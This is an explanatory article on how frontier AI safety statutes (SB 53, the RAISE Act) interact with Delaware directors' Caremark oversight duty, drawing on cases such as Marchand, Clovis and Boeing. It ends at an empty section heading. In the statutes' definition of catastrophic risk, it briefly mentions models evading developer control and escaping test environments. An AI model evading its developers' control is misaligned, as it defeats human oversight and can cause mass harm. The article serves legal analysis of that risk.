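# How frontier AI safety statutes make catastrophic AI risk a legal-compliance matter for boards

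## Directors' oversight duty and the difference between legal and business risk

Frontier AI safety statutes require developers of the most capable AI models to assess, manage and report the risk that those models contribute to a catastrophe. California has the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York has the RAISE Act. The European Union's AI Act contains comparable duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. All of these duties fall on companies, and none of the three laws is primarily about company directors.

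Under Delaware corporate law, the directors whom shareholders elect to supervise a company owe it a duty to monitor its operations. This is usually called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. Roughly two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, according to Meson, a corporate counsel at a New York investment bank. Shareholders who invoke the duty have had the most success when a company broke the law, and almost none when it lost money on a lawful business risk.

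A few years ago, a developer's promises to test its models for dangerous capabilities were largely voluntary, and a board that neglected them was, on the face of it, neglecting a business matter. The statutes may have changed that. If a law requires a developer to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, is a board that ignores the plan in the same legal position as a bank's board that ignores money-laundering rules? And is the board exposed only for neglecting the paperwork about the danger, or also for neglecting the danger itself, such as someone using a model to build a weapon or a model escaping its developer's control?

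Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) reported on May 14 that no Delaware court had adjudicated an oversight claim over AI risk of any kind. *Operational AI Washing*, a Law360 article by attorneys at the law firm Akerman, likewise reported no final Delaware decision applying the oversight doctrine to failures of AI governance. Guidance on how the duty applies to AI risk therefore has to come from older cases about hospitals, banks and software.

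### Who can sue a director, and for what

Delaware's judges, more than its legislature, created the directors' duties discussed here. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* describes the two main ones. The duty of care requires a director to take the care that a reasonably prudent person would think appropriate in the circumstances. The duty of loyalty requires her to act in good faith and in the reasonable belief that she is serving the company and its shareholders. A director who skims the papers before approving a merger is careless. Steering a contract to her own firm is disloyal, and so, less obviously, is deliberately failing to do something she knows the company needs from her.

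Directors can fall well short of these duties without being liable, because courts normally review their decisions under the business judgment rule. Under this rule, courts presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision was good for the company. If the decision had some rational basis, the court defers to it, however badly it turned out.

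When directors breach a duty, they injure the company, so the claim belongs to the company and the board decides whether to sue. Few boards will vote to sue themselves, but a shareholder can sue the directors on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Litigation* describes these suits as a necessary check on directors, with strict preconditions because they also disrupt the board's ability to run the business.

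The main precondition is that a shareholder must first ask the board to sue (a "demand") or show that asking would be futile. In an oversight case, showing futility usually requires showing that at least half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of personal liability. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), better known as SolarWinds, Vice Chancellor Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery explained that the complaint must plead particular facts, a stricter standard than in ordinary lawsuits, although the judge still takes those facts as true and draws reasonable inferences from them in the shareholder's favor. Oversight suits often end at this stage, which is why so much of this law consists of rulings on what a complaint alleged rather than findings after a trial.

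Most companies' charters contain a further barrier to liability. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute allows the charter, the company's founding document, to free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, even when they were grossly negligent. Lawyers call this exculpation. But the same section forbids the charter to excuse disloyalty, acts not in good faith, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law.

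The line between mistakes and bad faith follows what shareholders could sensibly agree to. An investor may well accept that directors will sometimes make mistakes, since people who feared ruin over every mistake would take too few risks or refuse to serve. It is hard to see what an investor would gain by agreeing in advance that directors may knowingly betray the company. A suit for damages over poor oversight therefore has to be based on bad faith.

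### Caremark and Stone v. Ritter

Caremark International was a healthcare company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Much of its revenue came from patients on Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs. Federal law forbade paying anyone to refer these patients. Hiring doctors to consult or do research was lawful in itself, and Caremark had such contracts with doctors who also prescribed its products. In 1994 a federal indictment alleged that a Minneapolis physician had received more than $1.1 million to distribute a growth hormone the company marketed. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid governments and private parties about $250 million in total. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the employees responsible.

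In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), an antitrust case, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that a board with no cause for suspicion need not install a "corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. Chancellor Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, declined to read that ruling as excusing boards from staying informed. He reasoned that a board cannot supervise without timely information, and that the federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 had steeply raised the penalties for corporate crime while rewarding companies that had programs to detect it. He concluded that a director must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system the board considers adequate. He treated the system's level of detail as a matter of business judgment and accepted that no system would catch everything.

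Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as an utter failure to attempt any reasonable reporting system, would establish the lack of good faith that liability requires. Allen thought a test this hard for shareholders to meet was also good for them, because it made qualified people more willing to serve on boards. He called the shareholders' argument "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment. He thought Caremark's directors faced little risk of liability because the company had an internal audit plan, a board ethics committee, standard contract forms and advice from lawyers that the contracts were legal. Formally, he only approved a modest settlement, so the most influential passage in this field comes from a case in which no director was found liable.

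The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's test ten years later in Stone v. Ritter (2006). AmSouth, a bank holding company, had paid about $50 million in fines and penalties to resolve investigations under the Bank Secrecy Act and anti-money-laundering rules, and shareholders sued fifteen current and former directors. Richards, Layton & Finger's *The AmSouth Litigation* (2020) attributes the outcome largely to a KPMG report on the bank's compliance program. AmSouth had a Bank Secrecy Act officer who reported to the board, a compliance department of nineteen, a security department led by a former Secret Service agent, and an audit committee that reviewed the program every quarter. All of this was in place before the bank learned it was under investigation. The court affirmed the dismissal of the suit because the bank had a compliance system and the directors had paid attention to it, even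 though the system had failed.

The Delaware Supreme Court's lasting change in Stone was to move oversight from the duty of care, where Allen had placed it, to the duty of loyalty. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* explains that the court treated good faith as a condition of loyalty rather than a separate duty, and that a director can be disloyal without any conflict of interest. The move matters because exculpation clauses no longer cover oversight failures, though Gibson Dunn (2006) mentioned it only as a tangent likely to prompt law-review articles. It also makes those failures hard to prove, because a shareholder now has to show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Compliance Week reported that the ruling ended any fear that the court was giving up its traditional protection of directors.

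### The three claims

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted a working definition of bad faith in its 2006 Disney decision. A director acts in bad faith if she intentionally pursues a purpose other than the company's best interests, intends to violate "applicable positive law", or intentionally fails to act in the face of a known duty. Positive law means the binding rules of a legislature or regulator, as opposed to voluntary standards and good practice. Shareholders of companies that have broken positive law base three kinds of claim on this definition.

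A reporting-system claim alleges that directors made no good-faith effort to set up board-level reporting on a central compliance risk. Plaintiffs need not show that directors were warned, because the alleged failure is the lack of a system that would have warned them. The evidence is mostly that no committee was responsible for the risk, it was not a regular agenda item, and the minutes do not mention it. Proving these gaps may not be enough. In SolarWinds, the Delaware Court of Chancery read the precedents to mean that the lack of reporting must result from bad faith and does not by itself establish it.

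A red-flag claim alleges that directors knew of warnings of wrongdoing and consciously ignored them. A warning that reaches only a middle manager does not count, because directors cannot consciously ignore what they never learned. Better reporting therefore protects directors from the charge that they had no reporting system, but it also increases the number of warnings a plaintiff can later prove the directors received.

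A knowing-violation claim goes further and alleges that directors knowingly caused or allowed the company to break the law, even for profit. Allen considered this possibility in Caremark and put it aside because experts had told the board that the company's contracts were contestable but lawful. Honest reliance on advice about an unclear statute is therefore a strong defense to the claim. Boards of AI developers will be tempted to use it, because the statutes that apply to them are new and little or no case law settles what they mean.

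Practitioners often call the reporting-system and red-flag claims prong one and prong two of Caremark. The phrase "compliance prong" refers instead to the subject matter of oversight, the company's obedience to law as distinct from its business performance, and any of the three claims can arise within it. In its 2023 McDonald's decision, the Court of Chancery recognized a similar oversight duty for corporate officers within their own areas. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* applies that duty to a chief technology officer or chief AI officer who learns of a safety problem and does not tell the board.

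### Which state's law governs the directors

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its relations with its directors, wherever its offices and customers are. The law that the company broke can come from another jurisdiction. Caremark had its headquarters in Illinois, pleaded guilty to a federal crime and settled with agencies in all fifty states, but Delaware law determined its directors' duties. The Disney definition refers to applicable positive law without specifying a jurisdiction. On that wording, a breach of California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act can support an oversight claim in Delaware, though the leading cases all concern American law. The regulator pursues the company under the statute, and in a separate proceeding shareholders ask a judge whether the directors must compensate the company for its losses.

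Most of the leading American developers are Delaware companies. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a form in which directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. OpenAI's operating company took the same form in its October 2025 restructuring. Alphabet and Meta have long been ordinary Delaware corporations, although newspapers reported in early 2025 that Meta was considering a move to Texas. Public-benefit status widens the aims directors may pursue but does not relieve them of the oversight duty.

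SpaceX is the exception, having moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. In 2026 it acquired xAI, which makes the Grok models and was originally a Nevada corporation. Both states protect directors more than Delaware does. Nevada's statute shields them from damages by default, without a charter clause, unless their breach involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Texas enacted a comparable rule in 2025 for companies with publicly traded shares and for others that opt in. It also lets many of these companies bar derivative suits by shareholders who hold less than a set stake, which can be as high as 3 percent, or $30 billion of stock in a company worth a trillion dollars.

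The knowing-violation claim survives under either regime. The reporting-system claim is less likely to survive, because a shareholder would have to persuade the court that a board's failure to ask questions amounted to intentional misconduct. Delaware's test already requires something close to that, so the states may differ more in whether anyone can sue directors than in the standard for holding them liable.

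### Why breaking the law differs from losing money

In Allen's original account of the duty, the reporting system was supposed to let the board judge both the company's legal compliance and its business performance. But when he turned to liability, he considered only losses "caused by non-compliance with applicable legal standards". Later courts have largely kept to this narrower scope, with good reason.

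One difference between business and legal risk is how much discretion directors have. Companies exist to take risks with their shareholders' money, so directors may be bold or cautious about building a factory, launching a drug or spending billions on a computing cluster. Shareholders who disagree can sell their shares or elect other directors. But Delaware charters corporations only for lawful business, a principle the Court of Chancery stressed in the 2011 Massey coal-mining litigation, so directors have no discretion to decide that breaking the law would be worth it.

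Judges also doubt their ability to assess a business risk after it has gone wrong. When Citigroup lost heavily on subprime mortgages, its shareholders argued that the directors had ignored red flags, including a newspaper column by the economist Paul Krugman about a speculative bubble. The Court of Chancery rejected the oversight claims in 2009. It thought it almost impossible to tell in hindsight whether a board had evaluated a risk properly, and it feared that allowing such suits would undo the business judgment rule's protection. A statute removes much of this difficulty because the legislature has already decided what the company must do. The judge only has to determine whether the company did it and what the directors knew. A statute also makes bad faith easier to prove, because directors can hardly claim they did not know that the company must obey a law aimed at its main product.

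The boundary between legal and business risk is not perfectly sharp. The legality of Caremark's contracts was arguable when the company signed them, and a board that acts on a defensible reading of an unclear law but turns out to be wrong has accepted some legal risk without choosing to break the law. Directors have much wider discretion over business risk, which extends even to foolish choices.

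Shareholders who could point to no positive law have fared badly, most clearly in SolarWinds. Russian hackers had planted malicious code in the company's software updates, which affected up to 18,000 customers, and the full board had not discussed cybersecurity once in the two years before the discovery. The Delaware Court of Chancery nevertheless dismissed the suit, finding no bad faith and no violation of law. The shareholders had cited regulators' guidance on disclosure and a stock exchange's guide, neither of which was positive law on how to secure a network. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed, as Stanford Law School notes.

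Delaware courts have not settled whether oversight liability requires a violation of law. Glasscock observed that no Delaware case had imposed it for business risk alone, but he could imagine an extreme case that would justify doing so. A year earlier, in a suit over a data breach at the hotel company Marriott, another judge of the same court had treated cybersecurity as a proper subject of board oversight but dismissed the claim because there was no known lawbreaking. Before the AI safety statutes existed, a developer's board therefore could not safely assume that catastrophic risk lay outside its duty, but a shareholder suing over that risk would have been asking the court to impose liability for business risk alone for the first time.

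Writers on AI governance disagree about how much this matters. Meson treats a company's decision to deploy AI as enough to engage the oversight duty, with or without an AI statute, and regards the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, as mandatory in effect. That is hard to reconcile with SolarWinds, in which official guidance and an exchange's guide did not help the shareholders' case. A Stanford Law School post on AI systems that improve themselves is more careful. It acknowledges that no court has yet held the safety of such systems to be "mission-critical", the label that followed Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) for risks so central that the board needs its own reporting on them. It advises companies' lawyers to present AI safety to the board as a compliance obligation rather than a business risk. A memo to that effect could help prove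 what the directors knew, but it could not turn a voluntary standard into law. That requires legislation, which California has enacted for the developers covered by SB 53.

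## How earlier regulation brought safety risks under directors' oversight duty

Legislation had already made safety a legal matter for boards in several older industries. Between 2019 and 2021, Delaware courts allowed oversight suits to proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker, a cancer-drug developer, a drug wholesaler and the aircraft manufacturer Boeing. Contamination, disappointing drug trials and mechanical failures are ordinary hazards of those businesses, but regulators had written rules about all of them. All four rulings came before trial and were based on the shareholders' allegations. In August 2026, the Court of Chancery dismissed a second suit against Boeing's directors, although regulators had again accused the company of breaking the rules.

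### Marchand v. Barnhill and mission-critical risk

Blue Bell Creameries made little besides ice cream. In early 2015, a listeria outbreak linked to its products killed three people. The company recalled all its products, closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. According to Justia's *Products Liability Opinion Summaries*, Blue Bell then ran so short of cash that it had to accept a private equity investment that diluted its shareholders.

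Federal and state food-safety rules applied to Blue Bell's plants, and the company followed some of them. It had sanitation manuals, and government inspectors visited. The board met monthly and heard operations reports, which occasionally touched on food safety, according to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. But the board had no food-safety committee, no protocol requiring management to report on food safety and no regular time to discuss it, as Willkie's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand* (2019) explains. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) contrasts the listeria test results of April 2014 with board minutes that barely mention the plants. *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout* (Spivey, Phillips and Pryor, 2019) describes a series of warnings that reached management, none of which appears in the board's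 minutes.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal of a claim about the board's reporting system at Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. The court held that a board must make an effort to inform itself about any compliance issue "intrinsically critical" to the company's business, and it called food safety "essential and mission critical" for Blue Bell. The company's managers had decided whether an operations report to the board would cover food safety. According to JD Supra's account, the court said the oversight duty would be a "chimera" if leaving that decision to managers could satisfy it.

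The directors argued that the manuals and inspections showed a working compliance system. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court answered that a company can follow the rules on paper while its directors have no system of their own for monitoring food safety. The rules applied to the people running the plants, so obeying them did not show whether the directors were paying attention. The shareholders also did not have to identify a particular rule that the directors knew the company was breaking. It was enough that the law regulated the company's central danger and that the board had no way of its own to monitor that danger.

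Jones Day did not see the decision as a major change, and the court did apply the existing test from *Caremark* and *Stone v. Ritter*. But the decision had a larger effect in practice than on the legal test. *Duty of Oversight* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, observes that Delaware courts seemed more accommodating to oversight claims for a number of years afterward.

### Clovis and the drug-repackaging case

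Clovis Oncology's board did follow its central risk closely, so its shareholders needed a different claim. The company had no drugs on the market, and its prospects depended largely on rociletinib, a lung-cancer drug that was competing with an AstraZeneca drug for approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before a clinical trial begins, the FDA requires the company to agree to a protocol that sets how it will measure success. Clovis chose RECIST, a widely used standard. As the shareholders read it, a patient counts as responding to the drug only if a second scan confirms that the tumor has shrunk.

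Clovis told investors that about 60 percent of patients responded. According to the complaint, its directors had reason to know this figure included unconfirmed responses. At a meeting in June 2014, management told them the rate would improve as patients had their second and third scans. A later slide labeled the figure "Unconfirmed", and another compared a mixed rate of 46 percent for Clovis's drug with a confirmed rate for AstraZeneca's. The directors did nothing, and in July 2015 they all signed a prospectus containing the 60 percent figure. When Clovis published the confirmed rate in November, it was as low as 28 to 34 percent. The share price immediately fell 70 percent, erasing more than $1 billion in market value.

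In *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Slights (2019) thought a claim that the board had no reporting system was unlikely to succeed, because a board committee was responsible for FDA compliance and the full board reviewed the trial at every meeting. He let the claim that directors had ignored red flags proceed because the board included experts in drug development, the rules as the shareholders described them "were not nuanced", and anyone who understood those rules could see the breach in the slides. He distinguished the business risk "inherent in its business plan" from compliance with "positive law—including regulatory mandates", and concluded that a board must exercise more rigorous oversight where outside regulation governs mission-critical operations.

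The directors argued that FDA rules allowed unconfirmed responses in interim results for a drug on an accelerated track. Slights could not resolve that dispute so early in the case. He also warned that the shareholders might struggle to prove that poor oversight had caused the loss, because the drug may not have worked well enough whatever the board did.

AmerisourceBergen, one of the largest American drug wholesalers, owned a subsidiary that pooled leftover cancer medicine from vials and repackaged it in syringes. Federal law required such operations to register with the FDA and submit to its supervision, but the subsidiary avoided this by presenting itself as a pharmacy. According to Stanford Law School, the resulting criminal and civil penalties totaled $885 million. The board had received warnings for years, including an outside law firm's report on gaps in the compliance program, a former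 executive's whistleblower suit and a subpoena from the Department of Justice.

In Teamsters v. Chou (2020), the Court of Chancery let a red-flag claim proceed because the complaint supported the inference that a drug wholesaler's directors had consciously ignored warnings about its syringe business. That business was a small part of a very large company, but drug-safety law was central to the company's work as a drug wholesaler. A risk can therefore be mission-critical even at a company that does not depend on a single product.

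### Boeing's board before its reforms

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In the first crash, an automated flight-control system repeatedly forced the plane's nose down, according to LexPlug's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules govern the design and manufacture of airliners, and the agency had certified the 737 MAX.

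Vice Chancellor Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed both a reporting-system claim and a red-flag claim to proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that management decided when to raise it with the board. They also alleged that the first crash was a red flag, which the directors treated mainly as a public relations and litigation problem while accepting management's assurances about the plane. Zurn did not accept the aircraft's formal compliance with FAA requirements as proof that the directors had overseen its safety.

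Under the settlement, Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to governance reforms. It created an Aerospace Safety Committee of the board, promised that at least three directors would have expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety, and separated the jobs of chief executive and board chair. The next suit tested how much those reforms protected the directors.

### The 2026 Boeing decision

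On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts from the plug to repair defective rivets nearby. They did not put the bolts back, record the removal or carry out a quality inspection afterward.

The FAA grounded 171 aircraft and later alleged 97 instances of noncompliance, some at Spirit AeroSystems, which supplied the fuselage. The Department of Justice concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement that had spared it prosecution after the crashes. Before the ruling, Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) described the case as a chance for the court to expand directors' liability.

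Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed it instead. The board she described was very different from the one she had considered in 2021. Safety was on the agenda of every board meeting, and the new committee met at least twenty-three times between January 2022 and July 2024. A reporting process was meant to inform directors of significant safety incidents within twenty-four hours or as soon as practicable. The Audit Committee received an annual report on compliance risks, including incorrect records of manufacturing steps. The shareholders devoted ninety-five pages of their complaint to such reports and argued that nearly every update on manufacturing risk was a red flag.

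Zurn objected that this argument would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". She required warnings clear enough for the board to see that the company was breaking the law or otherwise heading for serious harm, and found that the reports fell short for several reasons.

Many of the reports concerned business risks, such as Boeing's inexperienced workforce after the pandemic, defective parts from its suppliers, and delays that forced employees to do some work out of sequence. Other reports gave the directors too little information. The compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned FAA letters of investigation and formal actions, but the shareholders did not allege that the board knew what the letters and actions were about. They argued that the letters concerned missing removal records, the failure behind the blowout, but relied on a later plea agreement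 to show it. Reports of debris left inside aircraft, unapproved parts and pressure on safety inspectors described real problems, but the complaint did not connect them to the missing bolts.

The reports about "stamping" came closest to a red flag. Employees were certifying manufacturing steps incorrectly, and in 2023 management told the Audit Committee that its efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. In Zurn's view, however, management was working on the problem through new training, root-cause analysis and better monitoring, and nothing indicated that the directors had to step in to prevent illegality. A board that receives bad news for two years but sees a continuing effort to fix the problem is therefore not acting in bad faith merely because the effort has failed so far.

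The shareholders also alleged a knowing violation of law, claiming that the board had approved production targets Boeing could not meet safely and legally. They did not allege that the targets themselves broke the law, and according to the company's records, management delayed production increases when problems arose. Zurn treated the targets as business decisions.

She explained the difference by quoting a 2023 decision: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." She also quoted its statement that directors lack the discretion "to consciously cause the corporation to act unlawfully".

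The contrast describes directors' discretion more accurately than it describes legal rules. Directors may accept a somewhat higher rate of defects in exchange for faster production if the planes remain lawful and safe to fly, but they may not decide that certain safety rules are too expensive to follow. The contrast is too neat for the rules themselves, because the parties in Clovis disagreed about what the FDA required, and Zurn herself accepted that a director who believes in good faith that she is acting lawfully is not disloyal.

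Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, read the ruling as narrowing the doctrine. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) describes it as reinforcing an already high bar. That reading fits the opinion better, because Zurn took nearly every element of her reasoning from earlier cases. Based on the ruling, Debevoise also advises boards to assign responsibility for mission-critical risks, have a process for escalating and fixing problems, and record their own engagement as it happens.

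The decision could tempt boards to prefer vague summaries. Slights thought the Clovis slides should at least have prompted questions from the board, yet Boeing's directors benefited from reports that mentioned FAA actions without explaining their subject. Clovis's slides showed the breach itself to people qualified to recognize it, while Boeing's directors learned from their reports only that a heavily regulated manufacturer was hearing from its regulator. Directors would lose the protection of vague reports if shareholders could show that they had asked for vagueness to avoid learning of violations, because that would itself be evidence of bad faith.

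### New York's cybersecurity regulation

Food, drugs and aircraft had been heavily regulated for decades when these suits arose. Cybersecurity is a closer parallel to AI, because companies long treated it as a business risk and regulators wrote detailed rules for it only recently. New York's Department of Financial Services adopted one of the most demanding sets of rules, 23 NYCRR 500, in 2017 and strengthened it in 2023. It applies to banks, insurers and other companies operating under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws.

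A covered company must maintain a cybersecurity program based on an assessment of its risks. Some requirements leave the company room for judgment, for example in how it tests systems for weaknesses. Others are closer to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company notified the department within seventy-two hours of determining that a reportable incident had occurred.

Unlike the food-safety rules in Marchand, the regulation also imposes duties on the board. The company's chief information security officer must report in writing at least once a year to the "senior governing body", normally the board or one of its committees. The report must cover the company's material cybersecurity risks, the program's effectiveness and plans to fix material inadequacies. The 2023 amendments require the governing body to oversee cybersecurity risk, to understand it well enough to do so (with advisers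 if necessary) and to confirm that management has devoted sufficient resources to it.

Every April the company must also file with the department either a certification that it materially complied with the regulation during the previous calendar year or an acknowledgment that it did not. An acknowledgment must identify the sections the company failed to meet and either give a timetable for fixing the failures or confirm that the company has fixed them. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer sign whichever document the company files. If a board saw an acknowledgment of noncompliance and then let the problem continue without trying to fix it, shareholders would have much of the evidence that plaintiffs in other cybersecurity suits have lacked.

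No Delaware oversight decision appears to have relied on this regulation. The cybersecurity cases Zurn cited in 2026 were the SolarWinds and Marriott suits, neither of which involved a known breach of positive law. She repeated the statement from SolarWinds that how much a company should spend on preventing crimes by outsiders is a question of business risk "absent statutory or regulatory obligations". This implies that the answer could change once such obligations exist, but no court has yet applied that reasoning to a financial company that broke New York's rules.

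The lack of suits may have practical causes. Because the regulation requires reports to the board, plaintiffs are unlikely to have the easiest claim, that a covered company had no reporting system. The penalties can also be too small to justify years of litigation. In 2022 the department fined Carnival, a cruise operator licensed to sell insurance in New York, $5 million after finding, among other failures, that its annual certifications were improper. The cybersecurity conditions of an insurance license are also peripheral to a cruise company's business. A data breach at a bank that had neglected mandatory controls on customers' accounts would be a stronger case.

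### A working test

Court decisions suggest four questions for deciding when a safety rule will support an oversight claim, all about the duty that the company allegedly broke. No court has set them out as a single checklist. Judges have stated some of these requirements outright, while others are inferences from how they reasoned about the facts.

| Question | Basis in the decisions | Illustration |
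|---|---|---|
| Is the duty binding? | Stated: Slights and Zurn both separate compliance with positive law from business risk. | SolarWinds' shareholders could cite only guidance on how to secure a network. |
| Is it central to the product? | Stated: the Delaware Supreme Court requires board-level monitoring of "mission critical" compliance. | Food safety was central to Blue Bell, which sold ice cream. |
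| Is it specific? | Mostly inferred from judges' remarks about the clarity of legal rules. | The trial rules in Clovis, as alleged, "were not nuanced". |
| Could the board know of a breach? | Directors' knowledge is a stated requirement for bad faith. That some duties make breaches easier to see is an inference. | Clovis's slides labeled the responses as unconfirmed. |

The importance of a duty's centrality, its specificity and the directors' knowledge depends on the type of claim. A reporting-system claim depends mostly on whether the duty is central, because the complaint is that directors never set up a way to learn about the subject. Blue Bell's shareholders did not need a precise rule. Specificity and knowledge matter much more to a red-flag claim. Zurn quoted a 2024 decision about the credit-reporting company TransUnion. That decision required "legal violations so obvious and material"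 that disregarding them amounts to bad faith, and a vague duty rarely produces such a violation. Centrality matters least in a knowing-violation claim, because directors are not allowed to break even minor laws for profit.

A duty with all four features can support a claim against directors, but shareholders must still prove bad faith. The FAA's requirement to record the removal of parts was binding, specific and central to building safe aircraft, and a board that asked could have learned whether workers were complying. Boeing's directors still won because the shareholders did not show that the directors knew of the violations or had deliberately avoided knowing.

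A company's own choices can also make a duty binding. No regulator required Clovis to choose RECIST over other ways of measuring tumors. But once Clovis wrote that standard into the trial protocol it had agreed on with the FDA, departing from it put the drug's approval at risk, and Slights treated the alleged departure as a failure to comply with regulation. An AI developer's safety plan could become legally binding in a similar way if a statute requires the developer to follow it.

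## What the California and New York laws require of developers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large AI developers to follow their own safety plans, much as Clovis Oncology had to follow its clinical trial protocol.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text as enacted. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature. On March 27, 2026, she signed an amending law that replaced the original text with one modeled closely on California's. The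 new text takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The amendment had two companion bills, A9449 in the Assembly and S8828 in the Senate. Hochul signed S8828, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The act is now in Article 44-B of New York's General Business Law. Its codified wording on definitions, frameworks, penalties, filings and rulemaking matches the text of A9449, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Summaries of the RAISE Act written before the amendment can mislead, because the original had much larger penalties and a different test for which developers count as large.

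### Which developers the laws cover

Both laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A "foundation model" is one that a developer trained on broad data, designed for general output and made adaptable to many different tasks.

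Anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model is a frontier developer, so the laws can apply to a company before it finishes its first one. The definition depends on how much computing power the company itself has used or intends to use. A startup that lightly adapts another company's model is therefore probably not a frontier developer, even if that model is a frontier model.

The other threshold is revenue. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies, so a research lab with little revenue of its own qualifies if it belongs to a company like Alphabet. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a startup that raises billions of dollars but sells almost nothing stays below the threshold, no matter how capable its model is. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends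 the RAISE Act* explains that the original act defined large developers by computing rather than revenue.

Only large developers must have a framework, and only they face the main civil penalties. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged in SB 53's findings that their models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

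New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and Empire AI, a research computing consortium. California's SB 53 has no comparable limits, and Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply outside California. This difference will rarely matter for the leading companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that a developer falls under these states' laws if it offers a model to users there, which practically every major developer in the world does.

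### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The two acts define catastrophic risk identically, and the definition is narrower than the phrase suggests. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must also be a risk that the developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to harm on a very large scale. Either more than 50 people must be killed or seriously hurt, or the damage to property must exceed $1 billion. All of that harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

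- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The weapons category is the clearest case of misuse. If a model could guide a small group through making and releasing a pathogen, its developer has a catastrophic risk to manage, even though the group would commit the crime. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum considers "expert-level assistance" a relatively high standard.

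The second category excludes some serious misuse. If a criminal uses a model to attack a power company but picks the targets and approves each step, he may be supplying the "meaningful human oversight" that takes the attack outside the definition, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion. The same attack would qualify if he gave the model a goal and left it alone. Neither act specifies how much oversight is meaningful, so a cautious developer would assess both cases.

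The third category, evading control, requires a risk of the same mass casualties or property damage, but not a weapon or a crime. A model that escapes a test environment and does nothing dangerous would therefore not meet the definition just by escaping.

Both acts exclude risks from information in a model's output if the information is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not to a competitor's chatbot that gives the same answer. The acts also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. Neither act counts a fall in share prices as property damage, so a loss like the one Clovis's shareholders suffered would not be a catastrophe under either.

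SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not cover many common complaints about AI, such as biased hiring tools or a chatbot's harm to a single user. Other laws may cover these complaints, and a board may have to oversee compliance with those laws, but the two statutes do not add to that duty.

The definition is broader on causation. According to Gluck, an earlier version of the RAISE Act would have required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in it. The current text requires developers to consider harms to which their models would materially contribute, even if someone else's wrongdoing would be the more obvious cause.

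### The duty to write and follow a framework

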